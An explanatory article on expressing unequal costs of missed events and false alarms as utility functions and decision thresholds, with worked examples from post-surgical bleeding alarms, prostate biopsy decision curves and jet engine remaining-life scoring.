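# Encoding unequal error costs as utility functions in safety-critical prediction

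## How a utility function turns a probability into a decision

Safety-critical prediction uses statistical and machine-learning models to forecast or detect harmful events, such as a cancer, a collision or a violent crime, early enough for someone to act. These systems can miss a real event or raise a false alarm, and in medicine, aviation, policing and transport, one of these errors usually does far more damage than the other. Designers can express that difference as a *utility function*, a table or formula that assigns a value to each combination of a decision and an actual outcome. The utility function and the model's predicted probability together determine when the system should act.

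The practice rests on expected utility theory, an account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* summarizes it as "choose the act with the highest expected utility" and gives the example of a doctor's appointment, which may catch a disease early or waste the patient's money.

### One patient and one alarm

A patient recovering from abdominal surgery may be bleeding internally. A monitor tracks pulse, blood pressure and blood tests, and a model uses them to estimate the probability p that the patient is bleeding. The system can page the surgeon or do nothing. Either action can occur with or without a bleed, so there are four possible outcomes, and the hospital has to assign a value to each.

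| | Patient is bleeding | Patient is not bleeding |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0 (true positive) | −1 (false positive) |
| Silence | −10 (false negative) | 0 (true negative) |

The numbers are invented, and their unit is the harm of one needless page, such as interrupting a surgeon or running a scan that finds nothing. A *false positive* is an alarm when there is no event, and a *false negative* is a missed event. A *cost* is a utility with its sign reversed, so a missed bleed has a utility of −10 and a cost of 10. The *cost ratio* is the cost of a false negative divided by the cost of a false positive, which is 10 here.

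Machine-learning textbooks usually call such a table a loss function. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning*, describes it as a record of how much the user cares about each kind of mistake, and gives a fire alarm as an example. If a house is worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner and calling out the fire brigade costs 2,000, a missed fire costs 1,500 times as much as a false alarm. If the house is worth 10,000,000, the ratio is 5,000, so the best rule for sounding the alarm changes even though the detector is the same.

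The *expected utility* of a decision is the average of its utilities over the possible true states, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a false positive has cost c_FP, a false negative has cost c_FN, and a correct decision has cost zero. Raising an alarm then has a cost only if the patient is not bleeding, which has probability 1 − p, while staying silent has a cost only if the patient is bleeding, which has probability p.

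Expected cost of alarm = (1 − p) × c_FP

Expected cost of silence = p × c_FN

The alarm is the better choice when its expected cost is lower:

(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN

Adding p × c_FP to both sides gives c_FP < p × (c_FP + c_FN), and dividing by the bracket leaves p alone:

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The right-hand side is the *decision threshold*, the probability above which acting has higher expected utility than not acting. Dividing the numerator and denominator by c_FP gives 1 / (1 + cost ratio). For the patient on the ward, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09.

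Suppose the model gives this patient a probability of 0.15. The expected loss is 0.85 for an alarm and 1.5 for silence, so the system should page the surgeon even though the patient is probably fine. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives a commercial example of the same result, in which a bank can rationally refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

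The formula can also be used to work out a cost ratio from a threshold. A system that alarms at probabilities of 0.25 and above behaves as if a miss were three times as bad as a false alarm, and one that alarms from 0.5 treats the two errors as equally bad. The *implied cost ratio* is the ratio that best explains a system's decisions, given the probabilities it outputs, even if nobody wrote one down. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) interprets thresholds for ADNEX in this way. ADNEX is a model that estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and surgeons can use it to choose between an advanced and a conservative operation. Clinicians often recommend a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine needless advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour.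 Clinicians from several countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%, which correspond to cost ratios from 19 down to 1.5.

### Four utilities, two differences

Correct decisions are rarely free. A patient whose bleed the surgeon catches in time still goes back to the operating theatre. The general form therefore keeps all four utilities, with TP and TN for the true positive and the true negative:

Expected utility of alarm = p × U_TP + (1 − p) × U_FP

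Expected utility of silence = p × U_FN + (1 − p) × U_TN

Collecting the terms in p and in 1 − p shows that the alarm wins when

p × (U_TP − U_FN) > (1 − p) × (U_TN − U_FP)

and the threshold is

(U_TN − U_FP) / [(U_TN − U_FP) + (U_TP − U_FN)]

Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) reach this result in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* by finding the probability at which both decisions have the same expected value, though their printed formula reverses the sign of one difference.

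Each bracket compares the two decisions within one column of the table, which represents one true state of the patient. Only these two differences affect the choice. If every bleeding patient needs a second operation that lowers utility by 3, whether the bleed is found early or late, the entries in the first column become −3 and −13, their difference is still 10, and the threshold stays at 1/11. If only patients whose bleed the system catches need the operation, the entries are −3 and −10, the difference shrinks to 7, and the threshold rises to 1/8.

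A table can therefore look very different from the one above and still encode the same preferences. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) always gives doing nothing a payoff of 0, and gives intervening a payoff of 1 − t if the condition is present and −t if it is absent. The expected payoff of intervening is p − t, so intervening is right exactly when p exceeds t. A miss is still harmful even though its payoff is 0, because the harm is encoded in the payoff of 1 − t for catching the condition.

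Elkan adds that in each column of a reasonable table, the wrong decision must cost more than the right one. If this holds in only one column, the same decision is best at every probability and the model is pointless. He also shows that multiplying all entries by a positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, doesn't change any decision. For a choice between two options, the four utilities therefore reduce to one number, the threshold.

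It is still easy to fill in the table incorrectly. Elkan's example is a German credit dataset whose published costs are 0 for a correct decision, 1 for refusing a customer who would have repaid, and 5 for lending to one who defaults. He objects that a refusal leaves the bank's money where it was, whoever the customer is, so both entries for refusal must be equal. A corrected table has 0 for any refusal, +1 for a repaid loan and −5 for a default. With these values, a bank with one customer for each of the four entries loses 4, and a bank that lends to four customers who all repay gains 4. The difference is 8, but the published costs give 6. The differences within the columns are still 1 and 5 in the corrected table, so the bank should still refuse above a default probability of 1/6. The published costs are therefore adequate for setting a threshold, but not for reporting what the system saved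 or lost.

### Where the framework comes from

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out expected utility in its modern form in their 1944 book on game theory. *Expected utility* (Quiggin, 2002) describes how they assigned a number to each outcome and valued an uncertain prospect by the mean of those numbers, with the probabilities known in advance. Leonard Savage dropped the assumption of known probabilities in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), deriving both probabilities and utilities from a person's preferences among acts. James Berger's textbook on statistical decision theory gave statisticians the working rule of choosing the action with the lowest expected loss given the data.

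Researchers in meteorology and medicine worked out parts of this independently. Flores and colleagues cite a 1922 paper by Ångström on the usefulness of weather warnings and a 1975 article in which Pauker and Kassirer weighed the costs and benefits of treating a patient. Elkan's 2001 paper became the standard account in machine learning.

### When the stated probability is wrong

A model's probability is an estimate from data, unlike the known frequencies in von Neumann and Morgenstern or the personal degrees of belief in Savage. The threshold rule uses this estimate as if it were correct. If a model assigns a probability of 0.15 to a group of patients of whom only 5 in 100 are bleeding, the system raises an alarm for each of them, because 0.15 is above the threshold of 1/11. At the true frequency, however, an alarm has an expected loss of 0.95 and silence has an expected loss of 0.5. Over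 1,000 such patients, the alarms lead to a total expected loss of 950 instead of 500, even though the utility table is correct.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 15% of patients with a stated risk of 15% should turn out to have the condition. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (Jakaite and Schetinin, 2026) works through an example with three equally large groups of patients whose true probabilities of osteoarthritis are 0.15, 0.40 and 0.75. A missed case costs twice as much as a false alarm, which sets the decision threshold at 1/3. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 1/3 classifies the middle group as positive and cuts the average cost per patient from 0.450 to 0.383, or about 15%. An overconfident model, which pushes probabilities too far towards 0 and 1, gives the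 middle group a probability of 0.229. Because this is below 1/3, the group is classified as negative and the entire reduction in cost is lost.

Flores and colleagues note that for a single fixed threshold, it is enough that cases scored above it have a true probability higher than the threshold and cases scored below it a lower one, even if the scores are not calibrated everywhere. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) makes the same point for decisions that depend on the weather, where calibration matters at the probability where the expected costs of the two actions cross. This is hard to check in safety work, because a high cost ratio moves the crossing point to very small probabilities. Seldin's fire alarm should sound at a probability of 1 in 1,501, and checking whether a stated risk of that size is right takes many thousands of cases.

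A well-calibrated model can also be useless. If 5% of all patients bleed, a model that assigns everyone a probability of 0.05 is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish patients who will bleed from those who won't. It lacks *discrimination*, the ability to rank events above non-events. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the event gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

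ADNEX ranked patients well but understated their risk. When Van Calster and colleagues examined its output for 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, its AUROC was 0.91, but there were 23% more malignancies than its probabilities implied. At the 10% threshold it missed 20 of the 434 malignant tumours (4.6%) and flagged 164 of the 460 benign ones (36%). These two error rates at the chosen threshold are the system's *operating point*. If a missed malignancy counts as 9 and a needless advanced operation as 1, the average loss is 0.38 per woman. The lowest loss in these data was 0.35, at a threshold of 6%. One would expect the best threshold to be below 10% for a model that understates risk. ADNEX was still worth using at 10%, since advanced surgery for everyone would have given a loss of 0.51. Worse miscalibration at the threshold can make a model harmful, meaning that the hospital would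 do better to treat everyone or no one.

### Declining to decide

Many systems have a third option. *Deferral* is declining to decide and passing the case to a person or asking for more information, and *abstention* is declining to answer. Either one adds a row to the utility table. Suppose a senior nurse can check the patient on the ward, always judges correctly, and takes 0.3 units of time. Silence has a lower expected loss than deferring to the nurse only when 10p is below 0.3 (p < 0.03), and an alarm does only when 1 − p is below 0.3 (p > 0.70). The system should defer every case in between. If the nurse sometimes errs, deferral has a higher expected loss and this range narrows.

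In *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction*, Foo and Chang (2026) apply the same reasoning to medical tests done in stages. A doctor should order the next test only if it lowers the expected cost of the eventual decision by more than the test adds in expense, delay and discomfort. A test that could not move the patient's probability across the threshold has no value for the decision, however much it refines the estimate.

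Doubt about the probability itself can also be a reason to defer. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, studied kidneys from deceased donors in the United States, which are offered to patients in order of priority. Some kidneys are so hard to place that they deteriorate while they are being offered, and skipping the queue might save them. The study set the cost of leaving a hard-to-place kidney in the queue at 1 and the cost of skipping the queue needlessly at 0.5, so a kidney should leave the queue when the probability that nobody accepts it within 100 offers exceeds 1/3. Two rule-based models each gave a range for this probability, and a model counted only if its whole range lay on one side of the threshold. The system deferred when neither model counted or the two conflicted, which happened for 1,393 of 21,574 test kidneys (6.5%). A more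 complex model stood in for the human reviewer, so the study does not show how well people would have handled those cases.

### Where designers can put the asymmetry

Unequal costs can enter a system at three places: after the prediction, during training, and in the score by which people compare systems.

Error costs can be applied after the prediction, through the decision threshold. The model estimates probabilities without regard to costs, and the designer sets the threshold from the utility table or by asking the people concerned. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, a two-way classifier uses a threshold of 0.5 by default. According to the library's tutorial *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, this is most likely wrong for the German credit data, where one error costs five times as much as the other. Elkan recommends training standard Bayesian and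 decision-tree methods on the data as they are, then computing the best decisions from the probabilities. When the costs change, the designer can adjust the threshold without changing the model.

During training, designers can alter the *training loss*, the quantity the learning algorithm minimises, for example by giving more weight to cases where mistakes do more harm. The training loss need not equal the utility function, and designers who carelessly combine a weighted loss with an adjusted decision threshold count the error costs twice. If the weighting has already multiplied the predicted odds of bleeding by ten, a threshold of 1/11 makes the system act as if one missed bleed were as bad as a hundred false alarms.

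The score determines which system a hospital buys or a research group publishes, but the two most common scores ignore the cost ratio. Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct, so a missed bleed and a false alarm lower it by the same amount. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients on a ward are bleeding, and each missed bleed costs 10 and each false alarm costs 1. A system that never alarms is 95% accurate and has a total cost of 500. A system that catches 45 of the 50 bleeds but raises 155 false alarms is 84% accurate and has a total cost of 205.

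AUROC depends only on how a model ranks cases, so it reflects neither error costs nor a decision threshold. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, even though no woman would then reach the 10% threshold.

Scores that grade the probabilities themselves also imply assumptions about costs, which Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) set out in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, gives equal weight to every possible division of cost between the two errors. The logarithmic score puts unbounded weight on extreme divisions, where one error has almost no cost, so always alarming or never alarming does about as well as any model. A hospital that knows its own cost ratio can avoid these assumptions by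 comparing systems on average cost per patient. Van Calster and colleagues still recommend reporting AUROC with a calibration plot and a measure of clinical utility, since a model that ranks patients badly will do so at any threshold.

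## Prostate biopsy: asking doctors and patients how many needless procedures one cancer is worth

Doctors look for prostate cancer by measuring prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood, and usually advise a biopsy when the level is high, for example 3 ng/mL or more. Only a small proportion of these men have high-grade cancer, the kind that benefits from early treatment. Others have low-grade tumours that might never have caused symptoms, and finding one can lead to unnecessary treatment. In one common form of biopsy, a doctor passes several needles through the wall of the rectum to take samples. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* lists the harms that earlier studies found: blood in the urine in 50–60% of men, infection in 2–3% and death in 0.09%.

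A model that estimates a man's probability of high-grade prostate cancer could spare many men a biopsy. Its two possible errors are a missed cancer and a needless biopsy, so the utility function has to specify how many needless biopsies are as bad as one missed cancer. Medical records don't contain that number, so someone has to judge it.

### From a threshold to net benefit

In *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers and Elkin (2006) proposed a way to find the cost ratio without a table of utilities. They start from the lowest probability of disease at which a patient would choose treatment. This threshold equals 1 / (1 + cost ratio), so they can calculate the ratio from it. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer has a threshold of 10%, and therefore treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a needless biopsy.

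The threshold then goes into a score called *net benefit*:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p_t / (1 − p_t)

Here n is the number of men, TP is the number with high-grade cancer who get a biopsy, FP is the number without it who get one, and p_t is the threshold. The factor p_t / (1 − p_t), the inverse of the cost ratio, converts needless biopsies into the same unit as cancers found. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) compare it to the exchange rate a wine importer needs to subtract costs in euros from income in dollars.

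Suppose 1,000 men have a raised PSA and 200 of them have high-grade cancer. At a threshold of 10%, each needless biopsy counts as one-ninth of a cancer.

| Strategy | Cancers found | Needless biopsies | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Biopsy everyone | 200 | 800 | 0.200 − 0.800/9 = 0.111 |
| Follow the model | 180 | 400 | 0.180 − 0.400/9 = 0.136 |

The model beats biopsying everyone by 0.024. Among these 1,000 men, it spares 400 a needless biopsy but misses 20 cancers. At nine needless biopsies to one cancer, the 20 missed cancers cancel out 180 of the biopsies avoided, which leaves 220. The model's advantage is therefore worth as much as avoiding 220 needless biopsies without missing any cancer, or finding 24 more cancers with no extra needless biopsies. These are equivalent values rather than actual results, so a patient leaflet that promised 220 fewer biopsies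 and no missed cancers would be false.

Net benefit ranks strategies in the same order as average cost per patient. Measured in needless biopsies, the average cost is 0.80 per man for biopsying everyone and 0.58 for following the model, again a difference of 0.22. Net benefit is more practical because a study that has tested a model already has the predictions and biopsy results, so the only other input needed is a threshold.

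The score also penalizes poor calibration, which AUROC does not measure. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* (2023) describes a comparison by Nam and colleagues of two models for men with a raised PSA. The Sunnybrook model ranked patients better than the PCPT model, with an AUROC of 0.67 against 0.61, but was somewhat miscalibrated. The paper reports that one model in the study had a lower net benefit than biopsying everyone because it underestimated the risk of cancer.

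### What people say a cancer is worth

The simplest way to find someone's risk threshold for a biopsy is to ask them. Vickers and colleagues imagine a doctor who would obviously not do a biopsy at a 1% risk of cancer but would at 99%. They then raise the low risk and lower the high one until the doctor is no longer sure whether to do the biopsy.

Health economists more often measure how good each state of health is, on a scale where 0 is death and 1 is full health. In a *standard gamble*, people choose between living in the state for certain and taking a treatment that restores full health with some probability and otherwise kills them. The probability of full health at which they have no preference is the utility of the state. In a *time trade-off*, they give up years of life instead. *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers*, a British study of a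 skin disease, offered people ten years in a described state or a shorter time in full health, and varied the shorter time until they had no preference. Someone who is indifferent between ten years with the disease and seven healthy years gives the disease a utility of 0.7. On a *rating scale*, people mark how good the state is. *Utilities Measured by Rating Scale, Time Trade-off, and Standard Gamble* (Morimoto and Fukui, 2007) reviewed 164 articles and found that time trade-off was the most common method (40%), ahead of rating scales (31%) and standard gambles (29%).

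A change of 0.01 in the utility of a needless biopsy, the mildest of these harms, is enough to change which men get a biopsy. Suppose interviews give a utility of 1.00 to a healthy man who has no biopsy, 0.98 to one who has a needless biopsy, 0.78 to a man whose cancer doctors find early and 0.60 to one whose cancer they miss. Missing the cancer lowers utility by 0.18 and a needless biopsy lowers it by 0.02, so the cost ratio is 9 and the risk threshold for biopsy is 10%. If the utility of a needless biopsy were 0.99, the ratio would be 18 and the threshold about 5%. At 0.97, the ratio would be 6 and the threshold about 14%.

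The choice of method can easily cause shifts like this. In *Transhiatal vs extended transthoracic resection in oesophageal carcinoma*, patients valued every hypothetical health state lower on a rating scale than in a standard gamble. Many analysts borrow their numbers instead of conducting interviews. *Systematic Review of Cost-Effectiveness Models in Prostate Cancer* found nine studies that relied entirely on one set of utilities, which Heijnsdijk and colleagues had assembled from a registry and earlier publications. None of the studies in the review explained its choice of values in the recommended detail.

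Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2010), in *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis*, consider standard gambles and time trade-offs too slow and too hard for the people answering, and rating scales too crude because they involve no trade-off. They instead use two scales from 0 to 100. A doctor marks how much regret she would feel after failing to give a necessary treatment, and how much after giving an unnecessary one. If she answers 60 and 30, she regrets the omission twice as much, and the threshold is 33%. They then derive net benefit from expected regret and get the same formula as Vickers and Elkin. The regret scales make the questions easier to answer, but there is little reason to think these marks will be more stable than other ratings.

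Researchers can also ask people how many unnecessary procedures they would accept to find one more cancer. In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* (2013), Boone, Mallett and colleagues asked 75 patients and 50 health professionals to make this trade for bowel cancer. Participants chose between a standard CT scan of the bowel and an imaginary enhanced version that would find one more cancer for every 5,000 people screened but raise more false alarms, each leading to an unnecessary colonoscopy. The researchers varied the number of false alarms to find the point at which each person went back to the standard scan.

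The median professional accepted 1,250 extra false alarms to detect one more cancer, while the median patient accepted 4,250. That was the highest number offered, so the true figure for patients could be higher. Of the 72 patients who completed the task, 27 never went back to the standard scan, compared with 3 of the 50 professionals. For polyps, growths that can turn into cancer, the medians were 22 for patients and 6 for professionals, a similar ratio.

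These answers are hard to take literally. The patients had heard that a colonoscopy perforates the bowel about once in 500 procedures. At that rate, 4,250 needless colonoscopies would cause eight or nine perforations in order to find one cancer. When participants refused every trade, the researchers showed them more slides about the harms, and 16 of 47 then changed their minds. In the scenario, 10 of every 5,000 people have cancer, and the standard scan finds 8.5 of them on average. If colonoscopy misses nothing, sending everyone straight to it would find the other 1.5 but add about 4,740 needless procedures, or roughly 3,160 per extra cancer found. Someone who really accepts 4,250, the median patient's answer, should therefore skip the standard scan, while the median professional, at 1,250, should keep it. Patients probably do tolerate far more false alarms than professionals, since the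 gap was large for both cancer and polyps, but the evidence for the exact ratios is much weaker.

Estimates of how many false positives people would accept to save one life vary just as widely. *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* found that people would accept 205 and compared this with two studies of breast screening. Sicsic and colleagues estimated that women would accept about 48 for each death avoided, while 37% of the women surveyed by Schwartz and colleagues would accept 10,000.

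### Drawing the curve and choosing its range

When people disagree this much, a conclusion that depends on one cost ratio won't convince many of them. Vickers and Elkin therefore plot net benefit over a range of thresholds, which gives a *decision curve*. For each threshold, the analyst calculates the net benefit of biopsying every man whose predicted probability reaches it, of biopsying everyone, and of biopsying no one. If one strategy has the highest net benefit at every threshold that reasonable people might hold, they can agree to use it without agreeing on the cost ratio.

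In *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) drew a decision curve for 740 men with a raised PSA, of whom 192 had cancer. Their model beat biopsying everyone at thresholds from about 10% upward, and biopsying no one at thresholds up to about 90%. They suggested that men's real thresholds lie between 10% and 40%, because a threshold of 50% would make a needless biopsy as bad as a missed cancer. Since the model was best throughout that range, they concluded that using it would improve outcomes.

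The 2019 guide stops at 20% and calls it unreasonable for any patient or doctor to demand a higher risk before accepting a biopsy. Part of the difference is that the later example concerns only high-grade cancer, which is worse to miss. But both limits are the researchers' judgement, and men in urology clinics often give a threshold above 20% when asked. Excluding these men from the range is odd when the method is supposed to respect differences in preference.

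Evidence about treatment can help justify the range of thresholds. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the two harms are equally bad, the drug's benefit equals its harm for a patient whose risk is 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. For a drug that lowers the risk by a fifth, the two are equal at a risk of 5%, so a more effective treatment has a lower threshold. For prostate cancer, the corresponding evidence would be how much longer men live when doctors find a high-grade tumour early.

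Whatever the basis for the range, researchers have to set it before they see the results. Otherwise they can pick the thresholds at which their model does well. *Development and validation of prediction models for diabetic retinopathy* comes close to this. It defines the reasonable range as the interval between the points where the model's curve crosses those of the two default strategies, which guarantees that the model outperforms both strategies inside it. Vickers and colleagues call this kind of reasoning a frequent and fundamental misunderstanding. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* follows the better practice. It set a range of 5% to 30% in advance for sending a sample to an expert or for further tissue tests, and it states the cost ratios at each end, about 19 and 2.33.

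If the best strategy changes within the range, the 2019 guide recommends concluding that the model is unproven, or useful only for people with certain preferences. Tsalatsanis and colleagues would go further and look up each doctor's own threshold on the curve to decide what to do for a patient. Vickers co-wrote both papers, so the difference reflects an open question about whether doctors should use a research tool with individual patients more than a dispute between rival groups. The more cautious position seems right for now, because people's answers vary so much with how they are asked.

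### A model that combines MRI and PSA

A recent example is the model in *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram integrating MRI findings*, which combines MRI findings with PSA to predict clinically significant prostate cancer. The study compared the model with a simple rule that recommends a biopsy when PSA density, the PSA level divided by the volume of the prostate, is at least 0.15. It reports results for about 260 patients at thresholds of 20%, 25% and 30%.

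| Threshold | Cost ratio | Biopsies avoided, compared with the simple rule | Additional cancers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 31 | 0 |
| 25% | 3 | 44 | 0 |
| 30% | 2.33 | 65 | 6 |

At all three thresholds, the model had a higher net benefit than the simple rule, biopsying everyone, or biopsying no one. The last two rows show that the choice between cut-offs depends on the cost ratio. Moving from 25% to 30% avoids another 21 biopsies, of which 15 were needless and 6 would have found a cancer. That is 2.5 needless biopsies avoided per missed cancer, which is worthwhile at a cost ratio of 2.33 but not at 3. It is a very bad trade for the doctor who would accept nine needless biopsies to find one cancer, a ratio that none of the three thresholds represents.

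The study also notes that net benefit was highest at the 25% threshold. This is no reason to choose 25%, because needless biopsies are weighted differently at each threshold, so the net benefits aren't directly comparable. A needless biopsy counts a quarter as much as a detected cancer at 20% and a third as much at 25%.

### Comparing and averaging across thresholds

Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, worked out what such comparisons assume. They compared decision curves with *cost curves*, which computer scientists developed to show a classifier's expected cost under different conditions. One type, the Brier curve, has the same thresholds on its horizontal axis as a decision curve. At a threshold t, its loss is

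Brier loss = 2 × [(1 − t) × FN/n + t × FP/n]

and the two measures are linked by

Net benefit = prevalence − Brier loss / (2 × (1 − t))

For the 1,000 men above, the model's Brier loss at a 10% threshold is 2 × (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.116, and the loss from biopsying everyone is 0.160. The second formula converts these losses to net benefits of 0.136 and 0.111, the same values as before. The two methods must therefore choose the same model at any single threshold.

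Decision curves and Brier curves can disagree across thresholds. A decision curve fixes the cost of a missed cancer at 1 and raises the cost of a needless biopsy with the threshold. A Brier curve fixes the sum of the two costs at 2, so the cost of a miss falls as the cost of a needless biopsy rises. Millard and colleagues consider prostate screening in which thresholds rise with age. Older men have fewer years to lose from a missed cancer and a higher risk of complications from the biopsy, so both costs change, as in a Brier curve, but not necessarily by equal amounts. There is also evidence that the cancers found by screening are more aggressive in older men. Millard and colleagues conclude that anyone who combines results across thresholds should work out the costs for the clinical situation instead of accepting the ones built into either curve.

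The same issue affects a single doctor who is unsure of the ratio between the two harms. Under expected utility theory, she averages each harm over its possible values and calculates the threshold from the averages. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that a missed cancer is 4 times or 19 times as bad as a needless biopsy, which correspond to thresholds of 20% and 5%. If she is sure how bad the biopsy is and unsure about the cancer, a missed cancer is on average 11.5 times as bad as a needless biopsy, and the threshold is 8%. If she is sure about the cancer and unsure about the biopsy, a needless biopsy is on average 0.15 times as bad as a missed cancer, and the threshold is 13%. If she fixes the sum of the two harms, as in a Brier curve, the threshold is 12.5%. She therefore needs to know which harm she is uncertain about to choose a threshold.

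Flores and colleagues want a single score for cases where the curves of two models cross. They criticize the developers of decision curve analysis for refusing to compute the area under the curve, which leaves no mathematical way to choose between the models in such cases. Their 2025 proposal relies on Schervish's theorem that every *proper scoring rule* is a weighted average of the losses at different cost ratios. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can't improve her score by stating a probability she doesn't believe. The theorem makes it possible to build a score that averages only over plausible conditions. Theirs is a modified logarithmic score that allows for unequal error costs and averages over prevalences between a lower and an upper limit, weighting them equally.

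Prevalence belongs in the same calculation because it shifts the cut-off in the same way as the cost ratio. Suppose a model was developed in a clinic where 20% of men have high-grade cancer and is then used in a clinic where only 10% do. The new clinic has to correct a predicted risk of 10% to 4.7%. A doctor there who wants to biopsy at a true risk of 10% should use a cut-off of 20% on the uncorrected model, the same change she would make if her cost ratio fell from 9 to 4.

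This correction assumes that men with high-grade cancer get the same test results in both clinics, and so do men without it. It would fail if one clinic saw its patients earlier, when their tumours were smaller. A model can also have the best average score and still be the wrong one for men who are especially worried about cancer. The score is most useful to a hospital that has to buy one model for everybody, while the curve shows which patients would have preferred a different one.

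### Sampling error and missing harms

Most published decision curves have no confidence intervals, which many statisticians would regard as a serious omission. Vickers and colleagues reply with the example of someone hurrying home who can take either of two buses. If past journeys averaged 30 minutes on one route and 35 on the other, she should take the faster one even if the difference isn't statistically significant, because she has to choose one and waiting for more data would only delay her.

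The argument works well when two options are equally easy to adopt. It is weaker when a hospital would have to abandon an established practice. Vickers and colleagues accepted in 2008 that doctors may in that case want to be confident that the new model isn't worse, and added that confidence intervals can help decide whether more research is worthwhile.

A more serious problem is bias from testing a model on the patients used to build it. The 2008 paper describes a model with 20 variables made of random numbers, fitted to 500 patients of whom 10% have the disease. It typically reaches an AUROC of about 0.70 on those patients, although the variables are unrelated to the disease. The usual remedy is cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly build the model on part of the data and test it on the rest. When Vickers and colleagues drew small samples of 77 men, 20 of them with cancer, from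 their biopsy data, net benefit at a threshold of 25% averaged 0.130, compared with 0.117 in the full dataset. Cross-validation lowered the average to 0.110, and 90% of the corrected estimates lay between 0.053 and 0.171. The size of the benefit was therefore very uncertain in these samples, but using the model was still clearly better than biopsying everyone, which would have a net benefit of only about 0.013 at this threshold.

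The basic formula also ignores the harm and expense of obtaining the prediction, which matters if a model needs an MRI scan or an invasive test. In the correction Vickers and Elkin included in their original method, the doctor states how many patients she would test to find one cancer if the test were perfect, and the analyst subtracts one divided by that number from the model's net benefit. In the example of 1,000 men, the model's net benefit is 0.024 higher than that of biopsying everyone. If a doctor answers 100, the analyst subtracts 0.01, and the model is still better. If she answers 40, the analyst subtracts 0.025, which makes the model slightly worse, so she should skip the test and biopsy all the men.

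When the target is high-grade cancer, a biopsy that finds a low-grade tumour counts as a false positive, just like one that finds nothing. Yet the low-grade diagnosis may lead to surgery or radiotherapy, with a risk of impotence and incontinence. The breast screening study by Sicsic and colleagues found a similar difference. Women would accept about 48 false positives for each death avoided, but only about 14 diagnoses of cancers that would never have harmed them, which makes one such diagnosis about as bad as 3.4 false positives. Two prostate models can have the same net benefit even if one recommends biopsy for far more men with low-grade tumours. Distinguishing them requires a utility table with a third column for low-grade cancer, and a second cost ratio.

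## Jet engine wear: penalising late predictions more than early ones

A model of engine wear predicts how many flights an engine has left before it reaches a safety limit. Engineers call this number the *remaining useful life* and measure it in cycles, with one cycle per flight. An early prediction is too low, so the airline overhauls an engine that could have kept flying. A late prediction is too high, so the engine reaches its limit while still in service. A doctor compares a biopsy model's probability with a threshold, but a wear forecast is a quantity that can be wrong by any number of cycles, so the utility function has to assign a value to errors of every size.

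### Simulated engines and a public contest

Few records follow real machines all the way to failure, and owners often can't share the ones that exist. NASA therefore simulated jet engines with a program called C-MAPSS. *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation* (Saxena, Goebel and colleagues, 2008) describes the method. Each engine starts with a random amount of wear, then its airflow and efficiency decline exponentially at a randomly chosen rate. The engine's health is the smallest of several safety margins, and the engine fails when that margin reaches zero. Because wear builds up slowly, NASA recorded one snapshot of the sensors per flight.

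These data were used in a contest at the 2008 conference on Prognostics and Health Management (PHM). Entrants received the complete histories of 218 engines and, for other engines, histories that ended some time before failure. For each engine in the second group, they had to submit one number, the cycles remaining before failure. On their blog, PHM Challenge (2008), the organizers called the system a "black box" and did not reveal that it was an engine. They also explained that "failure" meant reaching a limit for safe operation, like the wear bars on a car tyre, not an explosion.

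NASA later released four similar datasets, FD001 to FD004, and researchers still use them with the contest's scoring formula. *Calibrating Prediction Timeliness Through Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization for Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2026) calls the formula a de facto standard.

### What each error costs

Let d be the predicted life minus the true life, so that d is negative for an early prediction and positive for a late one. The penalty for one engine is

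exp(−d/13) − 1 if d < 0 (early)

exp(d/10) − 1 if d ≥ 0 (late)

and the score is the sum over all engines, with lower totals being better.

| Size of error (cycles) | Penalty if early | Penalty if late | Late ÷ early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 6.4 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 46 | 147 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 2,190 | 22,025 | 10.1 |

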